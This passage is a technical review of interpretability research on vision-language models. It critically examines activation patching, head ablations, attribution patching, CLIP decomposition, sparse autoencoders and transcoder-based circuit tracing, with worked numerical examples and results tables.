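Meng and colleagues (2022) used activation patching, which they called causal tracing, to find where GPT language models retrieve facts. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) adapted the method to BLIP, a VLM that generates text about images, in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They added random noise to the image, restored activations from the clean image, and found that restoring those in later layers affected the answer most.

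Noise corrupts the whole photo at once, so a patch that restores the answer may have restored information about the knife's height, its shape, or just the fact that the photo shows a kitchen. A noisy photo is also unlike the training data. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) therefore changed only what the question asks about. A language model rewrote the question, for example replacing "red" with "green". Segmentation software then outlined the object, and an image editor changed its colour. The researchers discarded about 10% of the edits after manual inspection, and kept only cases where the model was right about the original photo and its answer changed with the edit.

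With these edits, they found that LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP connect words with objects in roughly layers 5 to 10, and with attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. They also ablated each head by replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. In LLaVA, ablating the ten most harmful heads raised accuracy on their GQA questions from 84.7% to 88.5%, while ablating ten random heads left it at 84.6%. They chose the harmful heads using the same questions, which favours the method. But when they chose heads using only a tenth of the questions and rescaled those heads' outputs, accuracy on the full set still rose from 83.6% to 86.3%.

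The type of corruption can change the measured effects considerably. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) compared blur with the kind of noise used to train image generators. For LLaVA-1.5, the largest effect of restoring a single image token averaged 0.95 with noise and 0.64 with blur. For a Qwen model, it averaged 0.54 with noise and 0.80 with blur. The noise results also varied far more between repeated runs.

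### From the image to the question to the last token

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) used knockouts to find when image information reaches the other tokens. Their main model was LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They collected about 5,500 GQA questions of six types and used only those the model answered correctly. For each layer, they blocked a route in a window of nine layers centred on it and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer. For example, a fall from 0.90 to 0.36 is a change of −60%.

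Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image tokens caused two drops in probability. The first, in roughly layers 0 to 4, averaged about 60%. The second, around layer 10, averaged about 21% for four of the question types and was smaller for the two that compare or combine objects. Blocking only the patches outside the relevant objects caused most of the first drop, and blocking only the objects' own patches caused most of the second. In the middle layers, blocking the last token from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to 30%, while blocking it from attending to the image had little effect.

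Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question tokens first collect general information about the whole image, then information about the relevant objects, and finally pass the result to the last token. The knockouts support this order well, because each route matters only in some layers. The evidence that the first stage carries "general" information is weaker, because there are usually many more patches outside the objects than inside them, so blocking the outside patches is a bigger intervention. The window also makes the timing less precise, since a drop at layer 10 comes from blocking layers 6 to 14.

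The route that image information takes can differ between models and tasks. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used patching on synthetic and natural images and found two routes. In one, image information passes through the question tokens, as in Zhang and colleagues' account. In the other, it stays in the image tokens until later layers, where it moves directly to the last token.

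### The blue banana

A VLM that calls a blue banana yellow may have failed to detect the blue, or it may have detected the blue and answered yellow anyway. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They found that simple probes could recover the visible colour about equally well whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

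To test what causes the answer, they used pairs of photos showing an object in its usual colour and recoloured, such as a yellow banana and a blue one. They chose which layer to patch by using the logit lens to find where the visible colour overtakes the usual one at the last token. They then ran the model on the blue banana, patching in embeddings from the run on the yellow banana. Patching only the last token left 90–98% of answers unchanged. Patching every token changed 60–84% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one. The table shows how many of 100 answers changed in this way for five of the nine models.

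| Model | All tokens patched | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

The first column can't show that the patched layer is where the model determines its answer. In these models, later layers receive only the embeddings from the layer before. Once all of those come from the yellow banana, the model must begin its answer as it did for the yellow banana, whichever layer the researchers patch. The column also can't show whether the answer comes from the photo or from memory, because yellow is both the usual colour of bananas and the colour in the photo that supplied the embeddings.

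Patching the image tokens alone might not have been enough, so the image-only column is evidence that they still held most of the colour information the answer depended on at the patched layer. The zeros for text don't show that the text tokens held no colour information, because when only those tokens come from the yellow banana, the image tokens can still supply "blue" to the last token in later layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the image tokens alone had a smaller effect than patching everything, so some colour information had probably already moved into the text tokens.

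The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' knockout experiments, which suggested that the answer depends on image information the question tokens have already collected. The patched layer may have come before the question tokens had finished collecting this information, or questions about the colour of a single object may rely more on Salazar and colleagues' direct route.

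### Heads that let memory overrule the image

Many VLMs also make the opposite mistake and answer "blue" when shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries *usually* are. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested five models on such questions and found accuracies from 18% to 56%. They then studied the cases where a model gave the usual colour when asked for it and the visible colour when asked "What color is this strawberry here?"

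The two runs used the same photo but different questions. The researchers patched each head's output at the last token from one run into the other, in both directions, and calculated the normalised effect from the logits of the two colours. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads had notable effects. Most of these moved the answer towards that of the run the patch came from, and the rest moved it away. The researchers then zeroed the outputs of all the heads in the first group at the last token.

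As a check, they also selected heads by a different comparison, keeping the question fixed and changing the photo. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched to the other colour after each ablation. "Memory" means questions about the usual colour, and "visual" means questions about the colour in the photo.

| Model | Heads selected by changing the question: memory (%) | Same heads: visual (%) | Heads selected by changing the photo: memory (%) | Same heads: visual (%) |
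|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that VLMs report the visible colour by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory. The first two columns are strong evidence that these heads are necessary for the memory answers. But the heads may pass on the instruction in the word "usually" rather than the remembered colour. Without that instruction, the model would treat the question as one about the photo. The researchers acknowledge that differences in how the model handles the two questions may explain part of the result. They also found that most of the selected heads don't write a colour word into the embedding themselves, which fits with many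 of them directing information from elsewhere.

The last two columns show that "default" is a matter of degree. In the Qwen models and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads selected by changing the photo affect visual answers much more than memory answers, so answers about the photo also depend on particular heads.

The heads are not specific to colour. When the researchers repeated the selection on photos of other oddities, such as a snowplow clearing sand, they found 66 of the 74 original heads again. Ablating the heads selected on these photos changed 38–59% of memory answers and 4–14% of visual ones, though each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples.

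These experiments also qualify the claim by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues that last-token patching doesn't work in VLMs. Lietzow and colleagues patched the last token at every layer and restored most of the difference in the second half of the network, including when only the photo changed. For LLaVA-NeXT, which both teams tested, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues chose their layer based on a crossover about 40% of the way through the network. Information about the colour had probably not reached the last token by then.

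### When other components take over

Lietzow and colleagues would have missed most of the effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B if they had ablated only one head at a time. Of the answers that changed when they removed all 21 heads together, 85.5% stayed the same when they removed any single head. In PaliGemma 2 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head alone could change 58.7% of the memory answers.

This can happen even if the heads' contributions just add up. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 3 logits, and three heads each contribute 2 logits to that lead. Removing one head leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays the same. Removing two puts "red" 1 logit behind, so the answer changes. Measuring the lead therefore shows each head's contribution, which counting changed answers would miss. In these models, single ablations did reduce the lead, by 0.2 to 1.7 logits.

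Ablations are harder to interpret when another component changes its output in response and partly replaces what is missing. McGrath and colleagues documented this in language models in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. A small effect from an ablation can then mean that the ablated component normally contributes a lot to the answer but has a backup. Ablating the component and its backup together can reveal this, but the researcher has to find the backup first.

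InternVL-3.5 receives each image both as a small overview and as detailed tiles, so either version could act as a backup for the other. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, removed an object's tokens from the overview, the tiles, or both. The model's accuracy at naming the object fell by 9.5 points without the overview tokens and by 6.6 without the tile tokens, but by 50.1 without both. Testing only one version at a time would have suggested that naming hardly depends on the object's tokens.

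### Finding an object's position

Schaumlöffel and colleagues mainly wanted to know how VLMs locate objects, which a model must do to answer the knife question properly. They used 2,248 objects in 1,720 photos. Software removed each object and filled the gap with plausible background. To exclude objects that a model could guess from the rest of the scene, they kept only those that every model identified in the original photo but not in the edited one.

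One set of experiments replaced image tokens at the input to the language model with an average image token, or shuffled them. The table shows accuracy at naming objects and at locating them, with the locating accuracy averaged over three thresholds for how much the predicted box must overlap the true one. The random replacements cover 8% of LLaVA's image tokens and 16% of InternVL's, roughly as many as an object does.

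| Change to the image tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B, locating (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming (%) | InternVL-3.5-8B, locating (%) | InternVL-3.5-8B, naming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 58.1 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| Replace the object's tokens | 5.9 | 19.4 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Replace random tokens | 35.1 | 56.6 | 70.5 | 83.0 |
| Shuffle the object's tokens among themselves | 35.3 | 58.4 | 37.7 | 83.2 |
| Shuffle all image tokens | 1.9 | 62.4 | 4.7 | 81.2 |

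Both tasks depend heavily on the object's own tokens, but only locating the object depends on where those tokens are in the list. This helps explain why shuffling all image tokens barely lowered LLaVA's scores on the benchmarks in the first section, since many of the benchmark questions don't require precise positions.

The researchers also copied some of an object's tokens into the ring of positions around it, and the predicted box grew to match. They call this containerization, meaning that the model draws a box around the tokens that belong to the object, largely regardless of their arrangement. This describes LLaVA well, but in InternVL, shuffling the tokens within the object nearly halved the score for locating it, so their arrangement matters there.

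The activation patching experiment used 50 photos and their edited versions. Each patch copied the output of one attention head, at the prompt tokens, from the run with the object into the run without it. Nearly all heads had an effect close to zero. The exceptions were mostly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. In LLaVA, only two of the ten most important heads for locating the object were also among the top ten for naming it, and in InternVL only one was.

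Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the two sets of heads as largely distinct, but the overlap is well above chance. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top 50 heads for each task had 20 in common, whereas two random sets of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share two or three. Ablating the heads for naming also badly hurt locating. These results fit the researchers' conclusion that the model first identifies an object and then finds its position, but some of the shared heads may simply be useful for many tasks.

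*Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) applied similar methods to questions about spatial relations. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, only two or three of the top ten attention heads for locating an object were also in the top ten for judging its relation to another object. A model's ability to draw a box around a knife is therefore weak evidence about how it decides whether the knife is above a plate.

Many heads in both studies had negative effects, meaning that patching in their activations from the photo with the object made the right answer less likely. Patching one head creates a combination that no photo would produce, because that head's output reflects the object while the other heads at that layer reflect an empty background. Later layers may respond to this conflict in unusual ways. A negative effect can therefore mean that the head normally makes the right answer less likely, or only that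 its output conflicts with the other activations in the patched run.

### Important tokens away from the object

Kumar S and colleagues looked for the image tokens with the largest effects and compared their positions with that of the object in question. They started with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They corrupted the image, restored one token at one layer of the image encoder, and calculated the normalised effect on the matching score. Over 100 examples, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the object's box was 0.062. In six larger VLMs, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

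The measure of overlap that Kumar S and colleagues use makes the mismatch look worse than it is. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover. A patch that lies inside a box 20 times its size therefore scores only $1/20=0.05$. They give the example of a token with an effect of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, but that token could be entirely inside the object's box. Several other high-ranking tokens are better evidence of a mismatch because they had no overlap at all.

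Even those tokens may contain information about the object, because the image encoder mixes information between patches. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found that information about the layout of objects spreads across the image tokens, including those in the background. The result from Kumar S and colleagues also doesn't contradict the large drops that Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured. Kumar S and colleagues restored single tokens inside the encoder, while Schaumlöffel and colleagues removed all of an object's tokens after the encoder had finished. An object's tokens can matter greatly as a group even if restoring any one of them has little effect.

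### The same task in pictures and words

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) asked why VLMs usually do a task better in text than in images. They made a text version and an image version of each of five tasks. In the counting task, for example, the model counts the word "banana" in a list or the bananas in a picture. They then looked for each version's circuit, the subset of components that carries out the task, in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B.

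Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. The circuits here consisted of attention heads and single hidden units of the feed-forward networks at each token, and there are far too many of these to patch one by one. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used a form of attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. In the basic version, the estimate for an activation $a$ is

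$$(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}},$$

and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component at once. The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line. Suppose instead that the score is 0 until $a$ reaches 1 and then rises one for one. If $a$ is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, the true effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0 as well. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two runs helps. At 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, the gradients are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an estimate of $3\times0.8=2.4$. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over five points in a similar way.

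They ranked the components by these estimates and kept the fewest top-ranked components that preserved more than 80% of the difference in logits between the right answer and another one. To measure this, they replaced every other component's activation with its activation from a different prompt. Because this step intervenes on the model directly, it can reveal a circuit that looks good only because of a bad estimate.

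The circuits for the image and text versions shared only 18% of their components on average, after correcting for chance. The overlap was almost zero at the tokens of the image or list, 12% at the question tokens and 38% at the last token. Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts between the two circuits. At the question tokens and the last token, the part from the text circuit worked about as well in the image circuit as the original, and vice versa. At the image or list tokens, the swapped part did no better than random components. Different components can therefore do the same work, so a circuit may not be unique.

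They also found that image tokens become more similar to the corresponding text tokens in later layers, after the question tokens have collected most of their information. This suggested a fix called back-patching. The researchers run the model once, save the image tokens' embeddings from later layers, and then run the model again with these embeddings inserted in earlier layers.

Back-patching raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on factual questions to 17.8 for Pixtral on judging the mood of a scene. Pixtral's 17.8-point gain makes up about a quarter of the total across all 15 combinations of model and task. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, so some of the gain may come from that selection. As a control, they applied the same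 procedure to the text versions, and the gain was smaller in roughly 79% of cases. Back-patching therefore seems to help with images specifically, beyond the benefit of extra computation.

Attribution patching can be accurate in one model and badly wrong in another, so its estimates should be checked in each model, as they were for these circuits. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared it with activation patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example from "left" to "right", and measured the effect of each layer's attention output on the predicted movement. The correlation between the estimated and true effects was 0.946 in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. For changes of direction in π0.5, the estimates at several layers were close to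 zero while the true effects were large and negative. The two models produce their output differently from VQA models, but both contain a VLM.

### Patching a single direction

Replacing a whole embedding changes everything in it, including the knife's colour and shape. Researchers can test height alone by patching only one direction in the embedding space. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can appear to find the cause of an answer when it has instead activated a pathway the model wasn't using.

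An invented example with two numbers shows how. The first number is 1 when the knife is high and −1 when it is low, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, though a later layer would answer "Yes" if it were 1. Patching both numbers from a photo with a high knife into the run with a low one changes $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and the answer stays the same. Patching only along the diagonal direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives

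$$(-1,0)+\big[v\cdot\big((1,0)-(-1,0)\big)\big]\,v=(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1),$$

and the answer becomes "Yes". The direction seems to carry the knife's height to the answer. But the model never produces $(0,1)$ by itself, and the number that varies with height has no effect on the answer. Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2, a small language model. The danger is greatest when researchers train a direction to change the answer as much as possible, because training can find unused routes as easily as real ones.

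Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, since it also covers some explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. They didn't dispute that a patch can have an effect the original activation never had. Comparing a patch of the direction with a patch of the whole activation is a useful check, and it exposes the problem in the example. In a real model, this check can also make a genuine direction look like an illusion, because the whole activation may contain a second signal that cancels the first.

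## Splitting embeddings into features and tracing circuits

Patching a single direction in an embedding tests the knife's height only if we have found the direction that encodes it. The simplest candidates are single neurons, meaning coordinates of an embedding or hidden units of a feed-forward network. They usually make poor units because one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cellphones and rulers.

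The usual explanation is superposition. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, but a model can represent more properties if their directions overlap and few of the properties occur at once. In two dimensions, "knife", "plate" and "window" could have directions 120 degrees apart. An embedding of length 1 along "knife" has a dot product of 1 with the knife direction and −0.5 with the other two, and a later layer can set the negative values to zero. Each of the two coordinates responds to at least two of the objects, so neither has a clear meaning alone.

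Researchers hope instead to find features, directions that each represent one property, and to express every embedding as roughly a sum of a few of them. They could then label each feature, change it separately and trace its effects. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) points out that an embedding can be a sum of a few directions even if none of them means anything to a person.

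### CLIP's image vector as a sum

One model's output already splits into parts without any extra training. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that each layer of a vision transformer adds its result to the existing embedding. CLIP computes its image vector $M(I)$ from the final embedding of the class token, so

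$$M(I)=P[Z^0]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P[\text{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P[\text{MLP}^l(\hat Z^l)]_{\text{cls}} .$$

Here $Z^{l-1}$ holds the embeddings that enter layer $l$, MSA is the layer's attention, $\hat Z^l$ holds the embeddings after attention, and MLP is the feed-forward network. The subscript picks out the class token, and the matrix $P$ maps it into the space where CLIP compares images with text. The attention terms split further into one vector for each patch $i$, layer $l$ and head $h$,

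$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight from the class token to the patch, $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $z$ is the patch's normalised embedding. CLIP also normalises the class token before applying $P$. This step isn't linear, but Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation it uses for each image and treat them as constants. The sum is then exact for that image.

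The analysis covers only direct contributions, so if an early head changes what a later head does, the effect counts towards the later head. In the large version of CLIP studied most closely, replacing the direct contributions of all the feed-forward networks with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Most of the direct contribution came from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total.

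Each contribution is a vector in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so text can label it. Gandelsman and colleagues used 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, their method finds the description whose dot product with the head's contribution varies most across images. It then removes that direction from the contributions and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. One head's top descriptions were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Other heads got mostly colours, letters or numbers of objects. When the researchers replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto the directions of its 60 descriptions, and everything else with averages, the model still reached 72.77% accuracy.

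The descriptions therefore cover most of what CLIP needs for this task, but the short labels people give the heads are less reliable. The method always returns the best descriptions it can find, even for a head with no clear role. For one head, these included "Picture taken in Hungary", "Futuristic technological concept" and "Playful siblings". Versions of CLIP built on a convolutional network have few heads relative to the number of concepts, so *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) labels pairs of neurons and heads instead.

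To test the labels, Gandelsman and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to misclassify a water bird on land because they rely on the background. They picked out the heads whose labels described places and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. The table shows the accuracy of three versions of CLIP on the worst combination of bird and background.

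| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 (%) | ViT-L/14 (%) | ViT-H/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads, best of five tries | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

For ViT-L, removing heads based on their location labels gained 25 points, but removing random heads gained 10, so about 15 points can be attributed to the labels. The labels still successfully identified which heads to remove, though the effect is much smaller in the other two versions.

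### Sparse autoencoders

A head can contribute to many properties, and the CLIP sum says nothing about how to divide up an embedding in the middle of a model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a division. Researchers save many embeddings $h$ from one layer and train a small network to rewrite each as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

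Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f$ is that feature's activation. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|f\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises differences between the embedding and its reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most features to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Many recent SAEs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

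Take an invented embedding of three numbers, with both biases zero. The dictionary contains many directions, including $(1,0,0)$ for "knife" and $(0.6,0.8,0)$ for "low in the photo". Suppose that the SAE gives these two features activations of 2 and 1 and all others 0. Then

$$(2.7,\,0.7,\,0.1)=2\,(1,0,0)+1\,(0.6,0.8,0)+(0.1,\,-0.1,\,0.1),$$

and the last vector is the error. With $\lambda=0.01$, the loss is $0.03+0.01\times3=0.06$. Nothing in the loss mentions knives or height. People name the features afterwards by looking at the images that activate them most.

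Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, test a feature's name by changing its activation, reconstructing the embedding and adding the reconstruction error back. Without the last step, the output might change just because the reconstruction is imperfect. In the example, setting "low in the photo" to zero leaves $(2.1,-0.1,0.1)$. The dot product with the knife direction also falls, from 2.7 to 2.1, because the two directions overlap. A later layer that used this dot product to detect knives would respond more weakly, even though the knife feature's activation was not changed.

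### Do the features make sense, and do they control the answer?

Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on a CLIP image encoder. For a blue jay's wing, the most active feature seemed to represent blue feathers. Suppressing it changed the prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, suppressing a "sand" feature throughout a photo changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left other patches almost unchanged. They also found a CLIP feature for accidents that responds to both photographs and cartoons, but found no equivalent in DINOv2. These are good tests of the names given to these particular features. But the researchers found the features by exploring an interactive display, so the examples don't show how often a plausible name passes such tests.

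Pach and colleagues measured interpretability more systematically, with a score based on how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. Let $a_n$ be the feature's activation for image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to DINOv2. The score is the weighted average

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m} .$$

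(The paper's formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but this would put every rarely active feature close to zero, and the paper reports scores of up to 1.00.)

The best original neuron in each CLIP layer tested scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored at least 0.57, even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons. Part of this gap comes from how the score is calculated. After rescaling, an ordinary neuron gives most images a middling activation, so its score is close to the average similarity of random image pairs. The scores still largely agreed with human judgment in a test of 1,000 questions, where participants saw the top images for two neurons or features and picked the more focused set. The majority picked the set with the higher score 79% of the time overall, and 93.5% when the two scores were far apart.

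Making the features coherent made the reconstruction less accurate. With at most 20 features active per image on average, the SAE captured 66.8% of the variance in the embeddings. *Prisma* (2025) reports that SAEs for one CLIP model needed about 500 active features per patch to match the reconstruction quality of SAEs for GPT-2, which need 12 to 74 per word token. The CLIP model cuts a 224-pixel photo into 49 patches, so fully describing one photo at one layer would take about 24,500 activations.

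To test whether features can control LLaVA's output, Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE after its image encoder and set one feature to a chosen value at every image token. Given a blank white image and asked for a love poem, LLaVA wrote one about pencils when they raised a "pencil" feature. When they set a "knife" feature below zero, LLaVA's description of a cutting board omitted the knives but still mentioned the strawberries.

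In a larger test, they asked LLaVA to describe the white image in one word while fixing each of 1,000 features in turn. The similarity between the word and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of an image and a class name score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283, so the increase from steering was about half the difference between them. This shows that many features can influence LLaVA's answer. It is weaker evidence that LLaVA uses them for ordinary photos, because no photo would activate "pencil" strongly at every patch.

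Control also seems limited to a minority of features. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) could steer only 10–15% of CLIP's neurons and SAE features. The SAEs had thousands more steerable features than the model had steerable neurons, and suppressing selected features improved results on tests including Waterbirds.

Chiaburu and colleagues asked whether different measures of interpretability agree. They adapted a test from language models. In their version, a language model guesses what a feature detects, using the feature's activations and captions of the small image pieces that activate it. It then uses this guess to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

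Across 27 combinations of SAE type, image encoder and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although the SAEs reconstructed 89–99% of the variance in the embeddings. The scores did not clearly correlate with Pach and colleagues' measure. Vague captions could account for some of the low scores. In a survey of 16 people, human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.62, which supports the test. However, the survey covered only two features and 14 usable images, and the correlation's confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

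The measures may also disagree partly because of arithmetic. In this study, Pach and colleagues' measure gave values below 0.11, and for every encoder and dataset it was lowest for the type of SAE whose features were active least often. The formula that divides by the number of pairs would produce this pattern.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes an embedding at one layer but not how the model computed it. The obstacle is the feed-forward network, where every output depends on thousands of hidden units that have no clear meaning. A transcoder replaces this network with one made of features. It has the same form as an SAE,

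$$z(x)=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x)+b_{\text{dec}},$$

but its target is the feed-forward network's output for $x$, where an SAE's target is $x$ itself. A feature in a transcoder therefore has one direction that activates it and another that it adds to the embedding.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers of the language model in Gemma 3 4B. They used 360,000 examples of text, captioned images and questions about images. The main version has 163,840 features per layer, of which at most 48 are active at any token. From these they built an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another on a single prompt:

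1. Run the model on an image and a text. Record the attention weights, the scaling factors of the normalisations, the active features and each transcoder's error.
2. Hold the attention weights and scaling factors fixed. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and errors.
3. For each earlier feature $s$ and later feature $t$, calculate the contribution
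$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\;d_s^\top J\,e_t ,$$
where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is the direction it adds to the embedding, $e_t$ is the direction that activates $t$, and the matrix $J$ describes how the frozen layers in between carry one to the other.
4. Remove features and connections with little influence on the answer.
5. Have people name the remaining features and merge similar ones. The result is the circuit.

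In an invented example, a "knife" feature at an image token has activation 2 and adds the direction $(1,0)$. A head at the word "knife" gives this token a weight of 0.5 and otherwise copies its content unchanged, so $J$ halves every vector. A later feature at the word responds to the direction $(0.8,0.6)$, so the image feature contributes $2\times0.5\times0.8=0.8$ to its input. If an earlier word feature contributes 0.3 and an error term contributes 0.1, the total input is 1.2, two thirds of which comes from the image.

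The graph treats the attention weight of 0.5 as given. It shows that information moved from the knife to the word, but not why the head attended to the knife rather than the plate. For many visual questions, determining where to attend is a large part of the computation.

The graph also omits everything the image encoder does, because it starts from the 256 image tokens that enter the language model. The errors appear in the graph as nodes that nobody can interpret. Pruning stops once the remaining features account for 80% of the total influence and the remaining connections for 98%, which usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features for people to sort through. Yang and colleagues used attention rollout over the image encoder's last layers to see what part of a photo activates a feature. They acknowledge that these maps sometimes miss the relevant region, and rollout did poorly in the deletion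 tests described earlier.

### Four circuits in Gemma 3

Shown a hand with six fingers and asked to complete "The number of fingers in the image is", Gemma answered 5. In the circuit graph, image tokens activated a feature for the look of a hand, which led to features for the number five and then to the answer. Yang and colleagues found no feature for six, although they found one for groups of three objects in another example. They conclude that the model recognised a hand and associated it with five without counting the fingers.

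This account of a shortcut from the hand feature to the answer "5" is plausible. But the graph can't show whether the image encoder failed to pass on information about the sixth finger or the language model didn't use it, and the researchers leave both possibilities open. They also don't report what happens when they suppress the hand feature. If the model still answered "5", the circuit would be wrong or incomplete.

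The table lists the main claims and the evidence for each.

| Claim | Prompts traced | Intervention shown |
|---|---|---|
| A general "planet" feature leads to a joint image-and-word feature for Mars, then to the answer | Mars, with Earth for comparison | Mars features swapped for Earth features |
| A hand feature leads to "5" without counting | one hand with six fingers | none |
| Features group animals by appearance, so a sea otter activates a sea lion feature | one sea otter | none |
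| Simple sums in pictures partly use visual features | one incomplete equation | none |
| Features that combine image and word meaning appear only from about layer 20 | no count given | none |

The last claim seems to conflict with the researchers' own suggestion, about the picture of the equation, that lower layers may already combine image and meaning.

The one patching test shown used the prompt "This is the planet" with a photo of Mars. The researchers suppressed the features for Mars's appearance in the middle layers and set features from the Earth circuit to positive values. Later features and the answer then changed to Earth-related ones. The researchers judged the result by inspection, without a score or a comparison with other features of similar strength.

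Yang and colleagues also ran their interventions on a copy of Gemma in which transcoders replace the feed-forward networks. The swap intervention is therefore good evidence that these features can determine the answer in the copy. How closely the original model's computation matches the copy's depends on the transcoders' errors. They present their circuits as causal mechanisms, but for three of the four examples the published evidence is a graph that nobody has tested by intervention.

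### Changing two sets of features together

Reading a circuit as a chain of parts assumes that each part keeps its role when something else changes. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, tested this assumption in Qwen3-VL-8B and concluded that it often fails.

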